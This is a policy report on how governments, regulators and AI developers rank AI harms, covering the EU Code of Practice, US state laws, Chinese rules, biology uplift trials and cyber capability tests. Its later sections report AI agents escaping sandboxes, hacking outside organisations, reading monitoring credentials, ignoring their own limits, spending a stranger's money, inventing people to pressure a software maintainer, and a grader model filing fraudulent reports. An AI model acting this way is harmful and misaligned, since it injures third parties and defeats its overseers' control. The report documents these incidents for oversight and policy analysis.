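CAISI's budget has been $10 million a year since the 2024 fiscal year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that a loan from a government technology fund raises the total to about $15 million. The Commerce Department gave CAISI six groups of tasks in 2025, which leaves about $2.5 million a year for each if the money is split evenly. AI companies can easily outbid CAISI for the specialists it needs. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that recruiting them was difficult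 and that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources".

In July, Britain's AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. AISI has about a hundred technical experts, so CAISI probably has a few dozen people. The difference shows in the safety test documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, which listed several weaknesses that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. CAISI may have reported some privately, but there is no public evidence of this.

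CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor resigned within months, and NIST's head has since been acting director. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June controls, but Transformer found that the centre's work had little influence on the decision.

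By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and some of its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had reported a plan to move three senior officials to that office. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress its findings. Their fear is reasonable, because the centre had already stopped publishing the reports that would let outsiders notice such changes.

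Federal capacity extends beyond CAISI's budget. Cyberattacks are the first priority in the 2026 documents, and the NSA, a far larger agency than CAISI, is responsible for the most important test. Trump also gave several departments 30 days to strengthen the defence of government networks. The government has therefore probably put real capacity behind its stated priority on cyber risk, though the classified parts are impossible to check.

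The government has done much less to guard against the other harms on the list. CAISI leads the government's tests for biological and chemical risks, with help from other agencies, but Trump's June order did not assign any agency a biological equivalent of the NSA's cyber test. For models that hack on their own, the main federal safeguard is a promise by six companies to hire auditors.

Members of both parties want to give CAISI more money. In the summer the House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill, which would make the centre permanent and give it $20 million a year. That would double its regular budget, to about a quarter of AISI's. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum in committee but withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say exactly how much the work would cost.

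## How rules in the EU, US states and China list the harms to be controlled

The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary commitments. The European Union, California, New York and China have written different lists of harms into law.

A law turns a list of harms into duties when it also states who must act, what they must do and the penalty for a breach. The EU's AI Act states all three. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more computation than a set threshold. The developer must then assess risks such as biological weapons. If a risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment until, according to CSET, every risk it has identified is at an acceptable level. It must also report this work and any serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The fine for a breach can be up to €15 million or 3%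 of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The EU's four named risks

The AI Act defines systemic risk only in general terms. The Code of Practice, the voluntary guide to complying with it, names four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess:

- **CBRN:** attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging;
- **Cyber offence:** large, sophisticated attacks, for instance by a model that finds software flaws and exploits them automatically;
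- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions;
- **Loss of control:** for instance, because a model deceives people or copies itself.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the same steps for each risk. A company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates the risk and keeps monitoring after release. Its safety framework must describe the safeguards for each level of danger and forecast when a model will pass the highest level its models have reached so far. The company reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if a serious incident casts doubt on it. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication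 helps to assess or reduce the risks.

### How a company must look for other risks

A signatory also has to look beyond these four risks. It starts with broad risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The text published by the Future of Life Institute gives examples, including discrimination, privacy, public mental health and the concentration of power. The signatory adds lessons from monitoring, incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models, along with relevant information from the AI Office. It then examines the nature and causes of each possible risk and decides which count as systemic.

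The decision depends mostly on whether the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Suppose thousands of employers use a developer's model to sort job applications, and the developer learns that it marks down applicants from one ethnic group. Discrimination is among the Code's examples, so the company must consider it. But if an older, weaker model would have shown the same bias, the company can conclude that the risk is not systemic. The Code would then require no scenarios, tests or safeguards for it. The company makes this judgment about its own product, and it saves money if it finds that the risk is not systemic.

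### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Discrimination was a compulsory risk when drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice began. The first two drafts came out on 14 November and 19 December 2024 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024), and the third came out on 11 March 2025 (CADE, *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

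| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Discrimination | Sexual abuse images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Compulsory | Left as an open question |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, discrimination, loss of human oversight | Compulsory | Companies must consider them |
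| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, loss of control | Optional | Optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Example to draw on | Example to draw on |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* covered large-scale illegal discrimination arising from a model's own tendencies, such as bias in automated decisions about many people, but excluded deliberate misuse. Three months later, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) narrowed the list in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They wrote that some of the removed risks were serious but "better addressed" elsewhere, including in the AI Act's rules on AI systems and in data protection law.

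The draft Code also named large-scale fraud as a form of harmful manipulation, but the final one does not. The final Code restored a little of the coverage of rights by adding capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk that companies examine.

The digital rights group CDT objected to the third draft in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It points out that the Act's main protections against discrimination apply to an AI system, such as a recruitment tool, and seldom to the general-purpose model inside it. The firm that builds the tool has to address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing technical information, and it usually cannot retrain another company's model. The EU's law on online platforms requires only platforms and search engines with at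 least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to rights.

CDT also cited research finding that as models grew larger, they understood African-American English better but could become more prejudiced against it, which is evidence that some bias grows with capability.

The drafters' argument was reasonable, because discrimination depends heavily on how people use a model, and it is easier to test for in a finished recruitment tool than in a general chatbot. But their argument relied on the rules for such tools being in place on time.

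### The harms that wait until 2027 and 2028

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

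The high-risk category includes AI used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. Developers of these systems will have to check their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. Public authorities and some companies will have to assess the effects on people's rights.

An applicant rejected by a biased tool in early 2027 can still sue under existing equality law, but the tool's supplier will not yet have had to do the checks or keep the records that could help prove the case. The Code's drafters left discrimination to other parts of the Act, whose rules on it will apply 16 months later than the drafters had reason to expect. The Act's rules on faults in AI-equipped medical devices and machinery will apply last, although EU product safety law already covers those products.

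The Omnibus moved faster on sexual images, with a ban on nudification apps and AI-generated child abuse material from 2 December 2026.

### Who signed the Code, and what the EU can enforce

Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must meet the transparency and copyright duties another way. Meta refused to sign, complaining that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

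Signing gives companies a simpler way to prove that they comply with the Act, but their legal duties, which have applied since August 2025, are the same whether or not they sign. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to investigate model developers, order changes and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

When enforcement began, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the Code's four risks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to rights, so a company that assessed only the four could still face questions about discrimination. The duty to report serious incidents also extends beyond the Code's list to breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, as CDT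 notes.

The Commission began by sending two sets of requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). One set asked developers, which the Commission did not name, about safety, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The requests are legally binding, and the AI Office can test a model itself if the answers are inadequate.

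On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped their test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents, but her officials had learned of some cases from the press. The officials did not know how many incidents had occurred or which had happened in Europe. She described formal investigations as only a possible next step.

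Virkkunen said in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that the risks were currently mainly in cybersecurity. She warned of more serious future dangers, such as powerful models being used to develop biological weapons or terrorists getting hold of the models.

Staffing may limit enforcement of the EU AI Act. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. The Code's drafters had asked for 100 in the Commission's AI safety unit. Britain's AISI is larger, though it has no AI law to enforce. The EU also faces political pressure. Soares reported that President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. SaferAI, the French non-profit that scored the companies' frameworks, joined other groups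 in urging the Commission to use its powers early.

### What California and New York require

The two state laws cover only catastrophic risks, which they define by thresholds for deaths and damage and by three routes to harm. California's has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

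Neither state sets a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. New York's original act barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the March 2026 amendments removed that ban.

California gives some legal force to frameworks that companies once wrote voluntarily. A developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This also rewards vague wording, because it is hard to show that a company broke its promise if it only said it "may" tell the authorities about an emergency.

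New York's penalties are small compared with the EU's. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million for breaching the AI Act's rules for models.

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours, and a new office in its financial regulator will oversee developers. California's definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so the company's duty to report under California's law probably depended on whether the agents had deceived it.

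Federal politicians have tried to override such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so both acts stand unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. The White House has proposed that Congress do so. If Congress did this without adding duties of its own, probably no state or federal law would require large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks.

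### China's binding rules put political content first

China's main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company or university uses only internally. Providers must uphold "core socialist values". The list of banned content starts with content that incites people to overthrow the state or the socialist system, endangers national security, promotes separatism or undermines social stability. It then covers terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and harmful false information. A separate clause requires providers to take measures against discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age.

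A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report the matter. The authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee put this order into practice in a technical document that listed 31 risks in five groups, starting with violations of core socialist values and then discrimination. The document recommended a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in those two groups and at least 20 for each of the other risks. It gives discrimination more attention than American frontier laws do. Biological weapons and loss of control are not among the 31 risks.

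### China's guidance and research

Those two dangers appear in non-binding documents. The standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework describes risks and suggests remedies for developers and users. Its second version, from September 2025, warned that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and put more weight on preventing loss of control than the first had. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026.

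The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has produced something closer to an American company's safety framework. Its 2025 report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested models in seven areas:

- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research without adequate human control;
- strategic deception;
- self-replication;
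- collusion between AI systems.

The laboratory sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they influenced people effectively. The laboratory published an updated assessment in 2026.

Four of the seven areas concern what models do on their own. The seven do not include state security or social order. A Chinese developer faces no penalty for ignoring the laboratory's findings, but the authorities can shut down its chatbot for producing banned political content.

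### The binding lists side by side

| Harm | EU | California and New York | China, generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| State security and social order | Public security is one of five broad risk types | Not covered | First on the list |
| CBRN | Compulsory to assess | Covered if a model gives expert-level help | Not named |
| Cyberattacks | Compulsory to assess | Covered if a model acts without meaningful human oversight | Not named; other law applies |
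| Loss of control | Compulsory to assess | Covered if a model evades control | Not named |
| Manipulation and false information | Compulsory to assess if large-scale or aimed at key decision-makers | Not covered | Harmful false information banned |
| Extremist content | Example to consider | Not covered | Banned |
| Sexual abuse images | Example to consider; separate ban since December 2026 | Not covered | Banned as obscene content |
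| Fraud | Not named; may count as manipulation | Only theft by a model acting on its own | Not named; other law applies |
| Discrimination | Example to consider; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Not covered | Preventive measures required |

The state column covers only the two frontier laws, though both states have other laws on some of these harms. Every entry in that column also depends on the thresholds for deaths and damage.

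### Have the laws changed what companies track?

The best evidence that the EU and California rules have influenced companies' lists of harms is that OpenAI put manipulation back on a list in its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI also defines loss of control there partly in the EU Code's terms, as being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model, and partly with California's list of crimes: murder, assault, extortion and theft.

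OpenAI's document still sets no level of manipulation that could delay a release, which is good evidence against a large effect. The public document is a summary, and the AI Office may have a fuller version. But other signatories were also still working out how to assess manipulation. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting of the signatories' taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, on how to identify manipulation scenarios.

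Whether a company signed the Code also does not reliably indicate which harms it tracks in its own framework. xAI signed the safety chapter, yet manipulation was not among the main risks in the framework it published weeks later. NVIDIA is not on the Commission's list of signatories, but its 2025 framework included manipulation. Google signed and added manipulation to its framework, possibly because of the law, though it could have had its own reasons.

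Companies have also influenced the law. One consideration in the second draft was whether developers or researchers had already shown that they could assess a risk. The four risks in the final Code closely match the four areas that OpenAI had chosen for itself in December 2023, so the EU mostly held OpenAI to its own earlier list.

The law's influence on companies is clearer in China. Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, as the content rules effectively require. No Chinese rule requires developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, and Chinese companies ranked near the bottom when the Future of Life Institute graded companies on such frameworks.

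## Biological, chemical and cyber risks: how tests and incidents changed the order

Laws and company frameworks have listed mostly the same weapons and attacks since 2023, but the harms that lead companies to act have changed faster. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because of the risk of biological and chemical weapons. In 2026 OpenAI paused training because of cyberattacks and agents it had failed to contain.

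A harm usually moves up the ranking when testers get a worrying result and the company decides that a model has reached a capability threshold, or can no longer rule this out. Extra safeguards, a restricted release or a pause then follow. A harm can therefore move up before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous.

### Biology: safeguards before proof

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections against people seeking help with CBRN weapons and against theft of the model's weights. Unlike with earlier models, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold requiring these protections, though it had not confirmed this.

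According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's models were approaching its High threshold for biology in June 2025, and it described then how it would prepare. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for the user, and applied the safeguards that High requires, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

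Both companies were responding to tests of what the models knew and how well they could help with planning and laboratory problems, not to an actual attack. AISI's testers saw the same trend. By December 2025 they had found models that outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts do laboratory work they previously could not, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

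### What trials with novices found

OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much AI helps novices. Two studies from February 2026 measured this directly and got very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices using AI models with novices using only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The paper reported that the group with AI was about four times as accurate. Four of the task sets also had scores from experts who had used only the internet, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

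The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory rather than on a screen. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They had the models' safety filters switched off, so the AI group got more help than ordinary users would.

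Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks. With so few finishers, the trial could have missed a real effect in either direction. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it succeeded at one basic laboratory task about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI raised success on the main sequence by about a third, which would mean about nine finishers in every 100 people instead of the internet group's seven or so. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think it helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

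The studies are compatible, because answering a question about an experiment is easier than doing the experiment. Tests on a computer probably overstate how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested models that are now more than a year old, and the gap may have narrowed since, because both the models and people's skill in using them have improved.

Their results weaken any claim that chatbots have already made biological weapons easy for amateurs. They don't show that the companies were wrong to act in 2025, because a company needs evidence that a model is safe enough before releasing it, and a trial that can't rule out a doubling of success doesn't provide that evidence.

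Refusals and filters protect only models that a company runs itself. Another safeguard, for protein models whose weights are public, is to remove dangerous material from their training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this method was effective and selective, but further training by a user might undo it.

### Cyber: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. A model is Critical for cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal.

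OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading laboratory had slowed the release of one of its models over cyber risk.

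Eleven days later OpenAI explained how it was pacing development, including the two-week pause in some training. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff were expected to stop the activity if they could not confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Before the summer, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools.

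OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, and on 1 September it declared that Astra was its first model to reach Critical. The public test of hacking ability was of limited use by then because Astra had scored 100%, and OpenAI suspected that the model might have been trained on some of the answers. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke into a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

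OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough to release Astra 25 days after saying it could not rule out that the model had reached the highest threshold in its framework. In September it offered Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users within days. A small group of testers got first access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. The threshold thus delayed the model by weeks and narrowed access to part of it.

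When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past Astra, though OpenAI also has filters and account checks to catch what the model doesn't refuse.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment by the security company Irregular, concluded that attackers could use the model to put real systems at meaningful risk. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against hardened targets, so Irregular's findings were hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rating.

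### AISI's hardest test

AISI's results in December supported OpenAI. AISI staff had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company with valuable research to protect. The network had strong security and no planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

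Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The testers gave each model a goal and no further guidance. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Successful runs also quickly became faster and cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. In April the best model had only just beaten AISI's small and weakly defended network.

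AISI concluded that both models met OpenAI's Critical threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). But the test conditions helped them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and some of the network's standard protections were off. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

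Other conditions made the test harder than real life. AISI did not let a human help the models, and a larger budget might have improved their results. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also cautioned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

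### Agents that reached real systems

Until 2026 most evidence about loss of control came from experiments. In July OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. OpenAI (2026) reported that it then shut down and encrypted the unreleased model involved, and said it had never meant to release it.

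Anthropic then said that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, and Meta reported that its models had also reached real systems. In June an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in Australia, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

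| Who published the count | What it covers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by mid-October 2026 | Cases of agents misbehaving, of any kind | 19 cases |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Outside organisations that its models hacked in tests | 3 organisations |
| AISI, for tests in July 2026 | Unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |

These counts measure different things. OpenAI's includes cases that vary widely in severity. CBS News described one in which a model had written itself instructions to ignore its normal limits. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported another in which a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. A third model spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet after reasoning that the owner had effectively abandoned the money.

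Most of OpenAI's cases happened in May or June, but the company discovered or disclosed them only months later. The number of cases it reports therefore depends partly on how hard it has looked, and a laboratory that reports no incidents may have looked less.

AISI's count is the most informative because it includes the number of runs, though these were hacking tests with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not fully independent, since one agent left instructions and accounts in public that later agents found and used, so 21% is a poor guide to how Mythos 5 behaves elsewhere.

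In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

None of the agents seems to have been seeking independence from its makers. AISI says they acted as they did because they were trying to finish a hard task, had internet access, and had no instructions against using it in this way. In some runs, a mistake by AISI had led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task within the rules. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, suggested that automated graders had contributed to the Hugging Face attack by rewarding successful cheating during training. Forlini reported that in October one of OpenAI's grading models itself tried to submit fraudulent reports.

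The extra security added after July did not solve the problem. In September an agent in a supposedly sealed environment reached the internet and sent at least 20 questions to another company's chatbot, including one about the capital of France. A staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but nobody stopped the run for more than two hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. OpenAI's August plan had allowed 30 minutes for serious alerts. The company again paused training that involved tool use for its most capable models, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*.

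Anthropic believed in August that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The AISI incident makes that hard to accept without more evidence, although AISI had switched off one of Anthropic's protections.

Evidence on whether newer models behave better is mixed. In a test OpenAI built from the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. Four weeks later, AISI found that in its own simulations Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI may have trained Astra to avoid the kind of misbehaviour the company already knew about. AISI's result deserves more weight because a developer can easily train a model, even unintentionally, to pass the developer's own test.

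### Has cyber overtaken biology?

By the end of 2026, the governments and companies that had to make decisions were most concerned about cyber risk. OpenAI has rated its models High for biology since 2025, but only cyber has reached Critical. The American order of June 2026 made cyber ability the only trigger for early government testing, and Britain's AI minister named cyber risk first.

Concern about biology rests mainly on tests, and the best laboratory trial found no clear effect. For cyber, investigators have also connected AI with real attacks. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* described a campaign that Google disrupted as the first to use an unknown software flaw that attackers had exploited with AI's help. British officials linked AI tools to the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

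An engineered epidemic still ranks as the worst case, however. To be as deadly, a cyberattack would have to disable hospitals, power or water for a long time. Engineers can restore most computer systems, but deaths from an epidemic are irreversible. This helps explain Britain's heavy spending on biosecurity. It would be a mistake to relax biological safeguards because cyber risk has become more urgent.

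Cyber risk has risen in the ranking because models became expert hackers, and loss of control has risen mostly for the same reason. An agent that ignores its limits does little damage if it can't break into anything, but once models had these skills, agents that ignored their limits got into other people's servers.

### Do the tests overstate the danger?

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that test results predict real harm. A criminal who uses a commercial model faces refusals, filters and the risk of losing the account, and must then get past security staff watching for intruders. AISI acknowledges these barriers. The biological trial shows how much a benchmark can overstate what people achieve in practice. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, some commentators even wondered whether the agent incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products.

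The theory that OpenAI's disclosures were a stunt is weak. They led to two pauses in training, an apology would have been easier, and AISI, which sells nothing, reported similar behaviour in its own tests. The argument about barriers is stronger, but it applies mainly to well-defended organisations. The RAND policy institute's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking exercises that defeated most novices in 2025, even with eight hours and a leading chatbot. People with no cyber expertise can now solve all of them in under an hour if they can install an AI coding agent. Many small organisations have old software and nobody watching the network at night, so an attacker needn't reproduce AISI's test conditions to do damage.

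Further tests could settle much of this. AISI plans a new version of its network with one starting point outside and one inside, which will show how much the setup error mattered. A more decisive test would add a team of defenders and leave the models' safeguards on. AISI also hasn't measured how much the models help a human attacker. In biology, repeating the laboratory trial with current models would show whether AI now helps novices a great deal, but not whether it helps them a little, because confirming a rise in the share who finish from about 7% to about 9% would take roughly 2,500 people in each group. Records from real incidents would help most, if investigators published how many attacks involved AI and what those attacks cost compared with others.

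AISI thinks that models with public weights may reach cyber ability comparable to GPT-6 Astra's in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. In July, AISI found that the best of these models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap held, an equivalent of Astra would arrive between January and April 2027, though AISI warned that the gap might not predict how soon open models would match the most recent jumps. Such a model would lack the account checks and monitoring on which OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depends.

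## Extremist content and planned violence

When a company runs an AI model itself, its staff can read a suspicious conversation, close the account and call the police. Companies rely on these steps against extremist violence because their safety frameworks do not cover it. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) notes that OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists only as people who might seek CBRN weapons.

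OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 lists extremism among the kinds of content the company tests for, and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions extremism as a scenario in which testers tried to make the models misbehave. Heath found nothing similar in Google's document for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defined extremism in these documents, so a reader can't tell whether the tests covered recruitment posts, manifestos or bomb instructions.

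### The rules on paper

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", threats, intimidation, and the development, purchase or use of weapons of any kind. The same list includes real-money gambling. OpenAI does not rank the entries, so its priorities show only in how staff respond to breaches.

The ban on terrorism has the same wording as in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). In February 2023, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) already warned that users could lose their accounts for serious or repeated violations. The larger changes since then have been in enforcement, especially in what counts as a warning sign and when police are notified.

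Other companies' bans are also brief. Google's December 2024 policy bans users from facilitating violent extremism or terrorism, with exceptions for uses such as education and art. Anthropic's 2025 policy also covers content that supports extremist organisations. Meta's Llama licence lists violence and terrorism among illegal uses, while xAI's 2025 policy more generally banned seriously harming human life. Developers also train their models to follow these rules. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Meta used human feedback to make Llama 2 less likely to assist with crimes such as terrorism.

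### How a conversation reaches the police

Suppose a ChatGPT user asks when a concert hall is fullest, how its guards search bags, and why an earlier attacker failed. A nervous concertgoer or a novelist might ask any of these questions, but together they look like planning for an attack.

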